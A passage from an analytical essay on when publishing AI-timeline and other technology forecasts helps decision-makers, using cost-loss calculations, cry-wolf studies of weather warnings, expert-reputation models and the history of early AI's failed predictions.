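The event comes in only 4 of the 23 worlds with a "soon" forecast, so "soon" is wrong 83% of the time. But a user who prepares whenever the forecaster says "soon" pays 10 in each of those 23 worlds and loses 100 in the one world where the event comes without warning. The total cost over 100 worlds is 330, an average of 3.3, compared with 5 without the forecaster. A perfect forecast would reduce the average cost to 0.5, because the user would pay 10 in five worlds and never lose 100. This forecaster therefore saves the user an average of 1.7 out of a possible 4.5, or about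 38%.

The figure of 1.7 is an average that includes the 77 worlds where the user does nothing either way. A forecaster who has already forecast "soon" and is deciding whether to publish should use a larger figure. Given that forecast, the event has a 17.4% chance (4 in 23). If the forecaster stays silent, the user doesn't prepare and has an expected loss of 17.4. If the forecaster publishes, the user prepares, which costs 10. Publishing is therefore worth about 7.4 to this user, even though the forecast will probably be wrong.

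More false alarms reduce the forecast's value. If the hit rate stays at 80%, the value falls to zero at a false-alarm rate of about 38%, where "soon" means a 10% chance. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, a user who still prepares at every "soon" has an expected cost of 6.15, more than the 5 they would pay with no forecaster. A user who knew the false-alarm rate would work out that "soon" now means a chance of less than 8%, and would ignore it. ECMWF likewise advises users for whom a forecast has negative value to go back to deciding by how often the event usually happens.

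Published figures for the value of weather forecasts are often upper limits. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, and *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) both try many probability thresholds and report the value at the one that works best for each kind of user. Users must choose a threshold in advance, and the Australian weather research centre CAWCR warns that they may get less value if conditions change, if they chose their threshold from too few past cases, or if the forecasts are badly calibrated.

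Technology forecasters rarely have a known hit rate or false-alarm rate. Nobody can measure these rates for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) because, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, AGI hasn't arrived. But a user can calculate how good the forecaster would need to be. With a 5% starting chance and a 10% threshold, the forecaster must be at least 2.1 times as likely to say "soon" when the event is coming as when it isn't. This figure is the odds at the threshold, 1 to 9, divided by the starting odds, 1 to 19. The forecaster in the example is 4 times as likely. Judging whether a forecaster beats 2.1 is easier than estimating both rates.

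For other technologies, users can compare their threshold directly with the success rate of past forecasts, which is about a third for long-range ones.

### Why users should react differently

The next table varies the cost of preparing, with the same forecaster and the same loss of 100. The last column is for a user who prepares only when the forecast is "soon", whatever their threshold.

| Cost of preparing | Best choice without a forecast | Best choice after "soon" | Best choice otherwise | Value of the forecast | Value if the user simply obeys |
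|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare | Prepare | Prepare | 0 | −0.23 |
| 3 | Prepare | Prepare | Do nothing | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 5 | Either | Prepare | Do nothing | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 10 | Do nothing | Prepare | Do nothing | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 15 | Do nothing | Prepare | Do nothing | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 25 | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing | 0 | −1.75 |

The event has a 17.4% chance of happening after a "soon" forecast and a 1.3% chance otherwise, so the forecast helps only users whose thresholds fall between those two figures. It is most useful at a threshold of 5%, where the user had no reason to prefer either choice before the forecast.

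The user whose preparations cost 3 would have prepared without the forecast, so a forecast of "soon" doesn't help. Unlike the user whose preparations cost 10, this user gains only from learning when it is safe to stop preparing. A forecaster who publishes only alarming results therefore doesn't help this user, unless the user knows that the forecaster looked and found no cause for alarm.

Publishing only "soon", without a probability, also harms some users. A user who spends 10 on preparations avoids an expected loss of 17.4, so they gain 7.4. A user whose preparations cost 25 avoids the same expected loss, so they lose 7.6 if they prepare. If the audience has equal numbers of both, publishing "soon" does slightly more harm than good. If the forecaster publishes "17%" instead, the first user still prepares and the second can see that preparing isn't worth it.

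The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1977 that reliable probability forecasts are worth at least as much as yes-or-no forecasts to every user in this model. Richardson gives an example using real forecasts, made five days ahead, of whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall in a day. A single yes-or-no forecast gave up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast to users with thresholds near 30%, but no benefit to users with thresholds below 20% or above 60%. Probabilities from an ensemble, produced by running the weather model many times, helped everyone more, and over a much wider range of thresholds. Part of this gain probably comes from the extra runs rather than from stating the result as a probability. But turning the same ensemble into a yes-or-no forecast at any one cut-off helped a narrower range of users than the probabilities did.

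An overall score can hide this kind of value. Richardson's forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, scored only 0.06 on a standard measure of skill where 1 is perfect. That measure is equivalent to the average value to users spread evenly across all thresholds, most of whom would never act on a small chance of a rare event. The users who gained most had low thresholds, and they got about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast. A technology forecast that looks almost useless on average could likewise be valuable to the few people who can prepare cheaply for a rare disaster.

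### Lead time and reversibility

The basic model assumes that preparing prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only part, the threshold for preparing is the cost divided by the part prevented. For example, if the user hears "soon" so late that spending 10 can prevent only 50 of the 100, the threshold rises from 10% to 20%. "Soon" means a 17.4% chance, which is now too low to justify preparing. An equally accurate forecast that came earlier would have been worth 7.4 to the same user.

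Being able to undo a decision has the opposite effect. If the user can recover half the cost after a false alarm, for instance by reselling equipment, the threshold falls to about 5.3% and the average value of the forecaster rises from 1.7 to 2.65. The user can tolerate a false-alarm rate of up to 76%, twice as high as before. A forecaster with little confidence in a forecast can therefore help users by pointing out which preparations are cheap to reverse.

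Some preparations need renewing each year, such as keeping a team on standby. A user should pay for a year of readiness if the chance that the milestone arrives that year, given that it hasn't arrived already, is greater than the year's cost divided by the loss that readiness would prevent. Take the invented distribution of arrival dates with a median late in 2030, and suppose readiness costs 5 a year and would prevent a loss of 100, so the threshold is 5%. The distribution gives a 48% chance that the milestone hasn't arrived before 2031 and a 4% chance that it arrives during 2031. The user will only need to decide about 2031 in the first case, so the relevant chance is 4% divided by 48%, or 8.3%, and readiness is worth its cost. Comparing the 4% directly with the threshold would give the wrong answer. Readiness stops being worth its cost in 2036, when the chance falls to 1% divided by 28%,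 or 3.6%. If a team takes three years to train, the user has to decide about 2031 by the start of 2028, and a better forecast in 2029 would come too late.

These calculations cover a single decision. They leave out the loss of credibility from a false alarm, and they assume that publishing the forecast doesn't change the chance of the event.

### Do AI timelines change anyone's decisions?

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI models. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argued that the risk of catastrophe had been too high and too close for at least two years, so most new estimates of the date don't affect what anyone should do. She thinks a plan that has to change with every new estimate is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. She made an exception for the forecast AI 2027 because it covered much more than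 a date.

Elmore wrote that the exact level of risk doesn't matter much once the chance of catastrophe passes about 5%. In the cost-loss model, someone with this view has a very low threshold. If every credible forecast is above a user's threshold, another forecast is worth nothing to that user, just as the forecaster in the example can't help someone whose preparations cost 1.

But even a campaign for a pause might depend on dates. A commenter cited the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when it matters most. If he is right, campaigners need to know roughly when a pause will matter most. Elmore replied that a movement gains influence by using it, and that a frightening incident will help the campaign most if people have already heard of the idea of a pause. A better timeline model wouldn't settle this disagreement,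 which is about whether early campaigning uses up political influence.

Another commenter, tlevin, listed decisions that do depend on dates, including whether to cultivate the current US administration, whether to go to graduate school and when philanthropists should spend their money. He also pointed out that most people, including many who might take the most important actions, don't expect powerful AI within the decade. A timeline might therefore change a good deal for them, even if it changes nothing for Elmore's readers.

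People also disagreed about how precise a forecast has to be. David Manheim, thinking mainly of policy, saw no important difference between 90% unemployment arriving in five years and in seven, since the policies needed are the same. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda thought it matters whether AGI is two, five or twenty years away, but that finer distinctions often don't matter. Sarma and colleagues say that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 is "a distinction of limited operational consequence".

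A change in the forecast date matters to a user if it moves the event past one of that user's deadlines. A government that needs experts to test AI systems should start hiring with either date, so Sarma and colleagues are right about this decision. But one commenter observed that a person choosing which party to specialise in influencing should lean towards the Republicans if AI is likely to transform the world before the next US president takes office in January 2029. Moving the forecast from 2027 to 2030 could change that person's choice.

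### How much does preparing cost?

A common argument for planning around early dates is that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. In the model, this means *L* is very large. If *L* is large enough, the threshold falls below any probability a forecaster might give, which makes forecasts useless.

Sarma and colleagues object that this reasoning could justify almost any amount of safety spending. They also think people tend to underestimate the cost of preparing. Badly designed regulation can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. If preparing costs 30 rather than 10, the threshold for acting against a loss of 100 rises from 10% to 30%, so a 20% chance no longer justifies acting.

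They recommend starting with measures that help whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government and systems for tracking what AI can do. For other policies, they recommend different approaches. Security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building testing capacity too early does little harm compared with being unprepared for a dangerous capability. Help for displaced workers can wait until job losses appear, but governments have to build the means of providing it years ahead. In cost-loss terms, a single government has several thresholds for acting, so it should respond to the same forecast differently for different policies.

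Sarma and colleagues also point out that officials who know an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. The cost-loss model has the same limitation, because in it preparing reduces the loss but not the probability of the event. A government deciding whether to slow AI development needs one forecast of what happens if it acts and another of what happens if it doesn't.

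### Planning over a range of dates

*Timelines to what?*, an essay published by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, considers someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more useful until the end of 2036. If the person plans around a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, the options tie, because skipping the degree gives seven years of ordinary work and taking it gives five years that each count for 1.4.

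The essay then replaces the single date with a spread of dates. It uses AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effects. He places 15% of those decisions' total importance before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later. Going straight to work covers the 60 points up to 2036. Getting the degree loses the first 15 points but multiplies the next 45 by 1.4, for a total of 63, so it is slightly better.

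Finally, the essay adjusts for how much one person can achieve. Fewer people would be working on the problem if the critical decisions came early, so the essay multiplies the value of work by three in early scenarios and by one third in the latest ones. After this adjustment, getting the degree is worth much less than the alternative.

Small changes in the inputs would also reverse the answer. Without the last adjustment, the degree is the worse choice if the share before 2029 is 19% instead of 15%, with the extra four points taken from the years after 2036. It is also the worse choice if early work counts 1.3 times as much as later work, far less than the essay's factor of three. According to the essay, its factors may be totally wrong because they come from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question. A better estimate of how much more early work counts would probably be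 worth more to this student than a better timeline.

A forecast can change a decision and still be worth little. In the example, the options are at 63 and 60 points, so switching between them gains or loses only a few points. A forecast is worth a lot when it changes a decision and the wrong choice would be much worse than the right one.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord recommends planning for the whole range of credible dates for transformative AI. His own median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He compares a government minister who picks a convenient date from such a range to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also thinks waiting for certainty is a mistake because certainty will probably come too late for a good response.

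Planning this way still requires probabilities. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. It is a better choice than a quicker project if, given enough time, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good. If the chance were three in five, it would have to do more than 2.5 times as much good. Ord says a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, and in those cases only a large change in the forecast would alter the choice. Nanda similarly thinks the difference between five and twenty years matters but finer distinctions often don't.

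Different kinds of users may also need to focus on different parts of a forecast's range. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that, if humans avoid an AI takeover, the future would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point is therefore worth more in the 2035 scenario, and focusing on 2027 is better only if a person could reduce the risk by at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much there. According to the note, experienced researchers and policymakers plausibly could, but funders probably could not, because few projects can absorb tens of billions of dollars at short notice. These estimates depend on debatable judgements, including how bad it would be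 for China to gain influence, but they show how a researcher and a funder could accept the same timeline and reasonably plan for different years.

### Publishing a flawed model, or no number

In 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a criticism of the timelines model behind AI 2027. He objected most strongly to people basing life decisions on a model supported by so little evidence, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

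*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone. Publishing the model also let readers see why the forecasters thought 2027 was plausible, and let others improve on it. The forecasters thought it would be a shame if fear of having missed something kept everyone from publishing.

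The value of information supports part of this defence, because someone who rejects every model still has to decide somehow. There may also be no plan that works under every timeline. A person who expects AGI within a few years might take a job in state politics now, while someone who expects it in thirty might spend a decade gaining expertise. A compromise between these plans could be poor whether AGI arrives early or late.

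But a flawed model helps only if users know roughly how flawed it is. Suppose the forecaster in the example has a false-alarm rate of 50%, but users believe it is 20%. They take "soon" to mean a 17% chance, prepare, and end up worse off than with no forecast. titotal worried about this kind of mistake because casual readers could take detailed charts for rigorous evidence. *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 economics paper, also gained too much trust. Politicians used it to argue for spending cuts before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. Forecasters who defend an imperfect model as better than nothing therefore need to publish its likely error as prominently as its dates.

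Even the best available estimate is sometimes not worth publishing. In 2015 a market analyst had to estimate the size of the carbon-fibre car parts market in 2025. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that varied more than a thousandfold. The analyst persuaded his bosses that no estimate would help anyone make a decision, and explained this in the report's introduction. The rest of the report centred on a flowchart of ways the market could develop and how to respond to different events.

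The analyst was probably right not to give a single figure, because any figure would have suggested knowledge they didn't have. But even a range that wide can settle some decisions. If it ran from $10 million to $10 billion (invented figures), a company that needed a market of $20 billion to justify a factory would know not to build one. A company that needed $1 billion would learn almost nothing, and would do better to use the flowchart and wait for an event that showed which path the market was taking.

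## What a wrong forecast does to credibility

Users remember a failed forecast, and some of them may ignore the next one because of it. The calculations so far leave out this effect because they treat each forecast as the forecaster's last. The harm from lost credibility depends on how many users stop listening and on what they miss as a result. Most of the evidence on how many stop listening comes from weather warnings, and the studies conflict.

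### Laboratory experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the "cry wolf" effect in the 1970s and published a book about it in 1984. He told volunteers that they were about to get an electric shock, cancelled it, then threatened them again and measured their fear. They tended to be less afraid after a cancelled threat. Reduced fear is a plausible first step towards ignoring a warning, but people who are less afraid may still take shelter.

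In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), 354 students decided whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 simulated winter nights, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. Salting cost $1,000 of play money and leaving the roads bare on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worth the money when the chance of freezing was above 20%. The computer advised some groups to salt at a 10% chance, and others only at 20%, 30% or 40%. Between 53% and 68% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms, depending on the group.

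Students who received 38 false alarms from a computer that warned of freezing nights rated their trust in it at 2.33 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.63 for those who received 29. They also followed its advice less and made worse decisions. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the researchers called the effect significant but moderate. Raising the computer's warning threshold from 20% to 30% cut false alarms slightly but made no significant difference to decisions or compliance. At 40%, the computer missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and students again followed its advice less. People may therefore also become less willing to follow a forecaster who publishes only the surest forecasts.

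In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) estimated how much harm each wrong forecast did. Students played 100 rounds of a cost-loss game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. The price was 25 tokens in some groups and 75 in others. Before each round, 180 of the students received a forecast in the form of a probability, a recommendation or both. Bolton and Katok counted every wrong forecast, including misses.

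Each wrong forecast lowered the odds that a student would follow the next call to change course by an estimated 5% or so for students who saw probabilities, and about 9% for those who saw only a recommendation. Students followed such calls about nine times in ten with probabilities and two times in three without, so one wrong forecast reduced compliance by less than one percentage point in the first group and about two points in the second. Compliance also rose with practice, and one wrong forecast offset the gain from roughly two to four rounds.

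Wrong forecasts had no clear effect when the next forecast matched what students would have done anyway. Bolton and Katok suggest that people who lose trust go back to what they would do without a forecast. If so, credibility matters most when following a forecast means changing plans, as it usually does with early warnings about a technology.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more in areas where this share was one standard deviation higher. They also found that the harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit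 of longer warning times, so the weather service could not expect to save lives by issuing more warnings and accepting more false alarms, or by issuing fewer warnings to reduce false alarms.

These figures are the most worrying in this literature because they measure deaths, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 residents of places hit by one of 17 weather events, nearly all within a month of the event, and asked what they had done. If a county's false-alarm ratio over the previous three years was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

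The same survey makes it hard to say why. Nearly two-thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false. After allowing for other factors, the actual share of false warnings did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, and their impressions did not predict what they did. If people in the counties with the highest share of false warnings did not notice them, something else about those counties may have kept people from sheltering. Only 11% of the households responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

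Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. The average respondent lived in a county where almost 90% of tornado warnings had been false, but guessed that about 39% had been. The actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. The surveys were large enough to show a real disagreement with Trainor and colleagues. Taken at face value, their margins of error allow a fall of at most about 6% in the odds of acting for each ten-percentage-point rise in the ratio, a third of the fall Trainor and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Trainor and colleagues asked about an event in the past few weeks, while Lim and colleagues relied on longer memories.

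Respondents who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, the opposite of what the cry-wolf effect predicts. When Lim and colleagues asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen next time and 38% that they would second-guess the next warning. People mostly felt relief and gratitude when no tornado came. These answers are weak evidence of how people will respond to the next siren, but they don't suggest much resentment.

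Most older research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes also found no cry-wolf effect, according to Trainor and colleagues. But Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Joseph Ripberger and others that found false alarms and missed tornadoes both reduced trust in the National Weather Service and people's stated willingness to respond. Repeated false alarms in one place can also destroy trust almost completely. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that in the small town of Carnation, where the evacuation alarm kept going off by mistake, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming.

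One more false alarm probably does little harm where people receive many warnings. A persistently high rate of false alarms may do serious harm, but the best field studies have conflicting results on whether it does.

### How far technology forecasts resemble weather warnings

The counties in the southeastern surveys averaged about 12 tornado warnings in five years, while a technology forecaster may publish one prominent forecast in that time. Readers then have almost no record to judge by, so one wrong forecast can reasonably change how much they trust the forecaster.

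Suppose a user thinks there is a 70% chance that a forecaster is as good as the one in the worked example, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and a 30% chance that the forecaster is worthless and says "soon" half the time whether or not the event is coming. If the event starts with a 5% chance, hearing "soon" raises it to 11%. That is above the user's threshold of 10%, so the user prepares. If the event then doesn't happen, the chance that the forecaster is good falls from 70% to 48%. The next "soon" will raise the chance of the event from 5% to less than 9%, so the user will ignore it.

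A user who stops trusting a forecaster after a wrong forecast is acting reasonably, and is better off if the forecaster really is worthless. Losing trust does harm only to the extent that the forecaster deserved that trust. A weather service with thousands of past warnings would lose little credibility from one more false alarm, because its record is already known.

People can tell within the hour that a tornado warning was wrong, but they have to wait ten years to tell that a forecast of "within ten years" was wrong. By then, many readers have forgotten it or heard newer ones. Some will declare it wrong long before the ten years are up, and others never will because the forecaster has published a new date in the meantime.

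A wrong technology forecast may make people angrier than a false tornado warning does, because someone who changed careers in response has lost years. Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes, and people are glad to find the house still standing. But a technology that is late is often still advancing, which gives people a reason to keep listening, whereas the threat is gone after a false tornado warning.

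The damage to credibility depends partly on whether people blame the forecaster for the error. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% of respondents described a reasonable warning that didn't come true and 35% described a warning with no good basis. A technology forecaster who publishes the reasoning behind a forecast has some chance of having an error seen as the first kind. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also advises agencies that transparency can reduce scepticism. Neither source estimates how much credibility a wrong technology forecast loses, so the best a forecaster can do is try several estimates.

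### Adding credibility to the calculation

In the worked example, preparing costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100. The forecaster says "soon" in 23 of every 100 worlds and is wrong in 19 of them. Publishing whenever the forecast is "soon" saves the user 1.7 on average. Now suppose that each false alarm makes 20% of users ignore the next forecast, which would have been worth *V* to each of them:

*Expected credibility cost = 0.19 × 0.20 × V = 0.038V*

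Publication is no longer worthwhile when the loss from reduced credibility exceeds 1.7. This happens when *V*, the value of the next forecast, is more than about 45, or 26 times the value of the present one. If the next forecast is worth no more than the present one, the loss is only about 0.06.

Once a forecaster has concluded "soon", publishing is worth more, at 7.4, but the chance of a false alarm is also higher, at 83%. The next forecast's break-even value is still 45, which is now only six times the value of publishing.

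The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Value of publishing now | Credibility cost | Break-even value of the next forecast | Multiple of the present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.038*V* | 45 | 26 |
| 5% of users ignore the next forecast | 1.70 | 0.0095*V* | 179 | 105 |
| 50% ignore it | 1.70 | 0.095*V* | 18 | 11 |
| 20% ignore the next five, each worth *V* | 1.70 | 0.19*V* | 9 | 5 |
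| False-alarm rate of 30%, not 20% | 0.75 | 0.057*V* | 13 | 18 |
| Preparing costs 15, not 10 | 0.55 | 0.038*V* | 14 | 26 |
| Silence before the event also loses 20% | 1.70 | 0.030*V* | 57 | 33 |
| Silence before the event loses 50% | 1.70 | 0.018*V* | 94 | 56 |

How long the distrust lasts matters as much as how many people feel it. If 20% of users ignore the next five forecasts, the damage is the same as if everyone ignored the next one. More false alarms reduce both the value of publishing and users' trust. The forecast becomes worthless at a false-alarm rate of 38%, so near that rate even a tiny loss of credibility is a reason not to publish.

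The 20% is a guess. It is pessimistic compared with Bolton and Katok's laboratory experiment, where students became only one or two percentage points less likely to comply after an error. It is less pessimistic for a forecaster without a record.

The last two rows include the trust a forecaster can lose by staying silent. In 4 of the 100 worlds, the forecaster keeps a forecast of "soon" private and the event then happens. If half of the users stop listening as a result, the net loss of credibility from publishing falls by more than half. If 95% stopped listening, publishing and staying silent would lose the same amount of trust, so credibility would be no reason to stay silent. How much people blame a forecaster for silence depends on the forecaster's role. They expect a public agency to warn them and will blame it if it doesn't, but few will blame an independent researcher for withholding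 a forecast they never knew existed.

The table also leaves out the trust a forecaster gains by being right, which makes publishing look slightly worse than it is.

### How reputation changes what forecasters say

Forecasters who expect the public to judge them may change the forecast instead of withholding it. Economists have studied this with models in which an expert wants to appear skilled, and *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) surveys the main results.

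David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein (1990) explained why experts might herd. In their model, two experts choose publicly, one after the other, and neither knows their own ability. Able experts receive the same informative signal, while the others receive noise. If the two disagree, observers know at least one lacks ability. If they agree and are both wrong, observers may conclude that two able people were unlucky. The second expert can therefore protect their reputation by copying the first and ignoring their own evidence. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen later showed that herding can occur even when the experts' signals are independent. If AI forecasters behave like this, ten published timelines that agree are much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions.

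Valsecchi also describes Ottaviani and Sørensen's work on a single expert. If the audience takes forecasts at face value, the expert gains by skewing them to look better informed. A sensible audience expects this and discounts the forecasts. At best, the expert can convey the direction of their evidence but not its strength. A reader would believe "sooner than you think" but would not trust the difference between 17% and 30%, which a user with a threshold of 20% needs to know.

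Competition can push forecasters the other way, towards exaggeration. In a contest where the closest forecast wins and ties share the prize, a forecaster who wins by staying near the consensus has to share with many others. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that contestants therefore give too much weight to their private information and move away from the consensus. A forecaster who hopes to be remembered as the only one who was right has a similar motive. Whether reputation makes forecasts too similar or too extreme therefore depends on whether people punish forecasters for being wrong alone more than they reward them for being right alone.

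Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole (1996) modeled an expert who repeatedly revises a public decision as new evidence arrives. Able experts have more precise evidence, so at first a large response to new evidence looks like a sign of ability, and the expert overreacts. Later, a large change looks like an admission that the earlier decisions were wrong, so the expert changes too little. For the same reason, someone who became known for forecasting a dramatic date might revise it too slowly.

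Revising a forecast need not look bad, however. In a model by Wei Li (2007), an able expert's information improves faster than a poor one's, so changing a forecast can be a sign of ability. In *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions*, Ban, Azar and Mansour (2017) consider an audience that already knows how good the expert is and rewards each forecast by how much it raises the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Under these conditions, the expert does best by always telling the truth and publishing a new forecast whenever new information arrives.

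These mathematical results describe what forecasters would do under particular rewards, and they don't show how often real forecasters behave this way. But the public is far from Ban and colleagues' ideal audience, because it judges forecasts by whether they were above or below 50% and often doesn't know the forecaster's record.

### When people judge a whole field together

After a forecast fails, readers may remember that "the experts" were wrong but forget who made it. Suppose that 20 forecasters work on different questions in one field, and that a false alarm by any of them makes 5% of users ignore the next forecast from each. If each next forecast would be worth 17, a forecaster who publishes expects to lose about 0.16 through their own lost credibility. A forecaster who weighs only that loss against the 1.7 that users gain will publish, even though the expected loss across the whole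 field is 20 times as large, about 3.2.

The forecaster doesn't receive all the benefits either, since users keep most of the 1.7. Forecasters publish too little if they ignore other people's gains and too much if they ignore other people's lost credibility. Which error is larger varies by case. The damage to the field is also smaller if its members mostly repeat each other, because users lose little without the twentieth version of a forecast.

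Early AI research is a well-known example of a field that lost credibility because of its promises. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two American founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Neither had happened by 1968. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

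In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI research. In his 1973 report, he concluded that no part of the field had yet produced the major impact that researchers had promised. He was most critical of robotics and attempts at general-purpose intelligence, and less so of specialised automation and computer models of the brain. One of his main criticisms was that methods which worked on toy problems failed on larger ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. Public funding for AI in Britain then shrank to a few universities and did not recover until the 1980s.

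The most famous promises were American, but this loss fell on British researchers, including some who had made no such promises. A computer did beat the world chess champion, as Simon and Newell had forecast, but not until 1997, 39 years after their forecast and too late to help researchers seeking grants in 1974.

Failed forecasts were not the only cause of the cuts. Lighthill judged the results as well as the promises, and a dispute among AI researchers at Edinburgh had helped prompt the review. Researchers who made modest forecasts and got the same results might have lost their funding too. They might also have received less to begin with, so the promises could have brought the field more money than they later cost it.

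### The charge of crying wolf over AI

People who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe are now also accused of crying wolf. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had this problem because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. Kokotajlo and his colleagues faced the same accusation when they pushed back the dates in their AI 2027 forecast.

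One reply is that very few dated forecasts of catastrophe have failed. Two of the best-known warnings of 2023, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models and a short statement about the risk of extinction, gave no date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that year that AI smarter than humans might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call his forecast a false alarm before 2043.

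Defenders also point out that asking for precautions is different from forecasting disaster. By the cost-loss rule, someone may reasonably want strict rules for a system that has a 95% chance of being harmless. But the public may not make the distinction, and some proposals look worse in hindsight. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, placed models trained with as few as 10²³ operations in a class that it thought could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Companies had already released models above that level without disaster. Although the proposal contained no forecast, it could still reduce trust in its supporters.

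A warning without a date can never be proved wrong, so it can't earn credibility by being right. *Consider chilling out in 2028* compares talk of AI doom to an audio illusion in which a looping tone seems to rise forever. It proposed in 2025 that people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation at the start of 2028 feels much the same as it did in 2025. A commenter objected that most people with short timelines thought 2032–2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would contradict few of them.

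The objection is sound about dates. Even the invented forecaster whose most likely year was 2028 gave a 90% chance that the milestone would not arrive before then. But the proposal addresses a real problem, because people can always move an undated danger further into the future. Publishing a probability for each year, as Lehmann recommends, would solve part of this problem. Forecasters can also state in advance what they expect to see before the milestone arrives.

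In 2023, when scientists and company heads were warning of extinction, some of the people most worried about AI raised this charge themselves. They feared that the campaign had succeeded too early. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, politicians who had staked their reputations on the issue might look foolish by 2028, just as the real danger was approaching. Others answered that AI would keep doing impressive things, so nobody would laugh at the concern. AI has kept advancing since then.

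Even if AI progress is impressive, forecasters can lose credibility about its dangers. If people use powerful AI every day and mostly benefit, they may decide that the forecasters were right about the technology but wrong about the danger.

The calculation also makes crying wolf a more serious worry here than in most fields. Publishing stopped being worthwhile only if the next forecast was worth 26 times as much as the present one, and a warning shortly before a catastrophe could easily be worth that. But that value is fully at risk only if the distrust lasts until then and people's response depends on this forecaster. Suppose the later warning would be worth 100, and each condition independently has a 60% chance of holding. The expected value at risk is then 36, below the break-even of 45, so the forecaster should publish. If each condition has a 70% chance, the value at risk is 49, and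 silence is slightly better.

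## How publication changes what other actors do

A forecast can also change whether and when the event happens. Investors who read that a technology is ten years away may fund it, and officials who read that it is dangerous may restrict it. The cost-loss calculations did not include this effect.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because people would react to any authoritative forecast, and their reactions would make it wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes his argument and the answer that three scholars gave in 1954.

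*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguishes private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which do, and asks whether a public prediction can still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election polls. All three concluded that a correct public prediction exists as long as the outcome stays within limits and changes smoothly with the forecast.

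In an invented example, companies invest more in a technology when they expect it sooner, so it arrives after 10 years plus 0.3 times the number of years people expect. If people expect 20 years, it takes 16. A forecaster who privately predicts 16 is right. If the forecaster publishes 16 and everyone believes it, the technology takes 14.8 years. Publishing 14.8 instead would bring it down to about 14.4. The only published forecast that would come true is about 14.3 years, which is 10 divided by 0.7.

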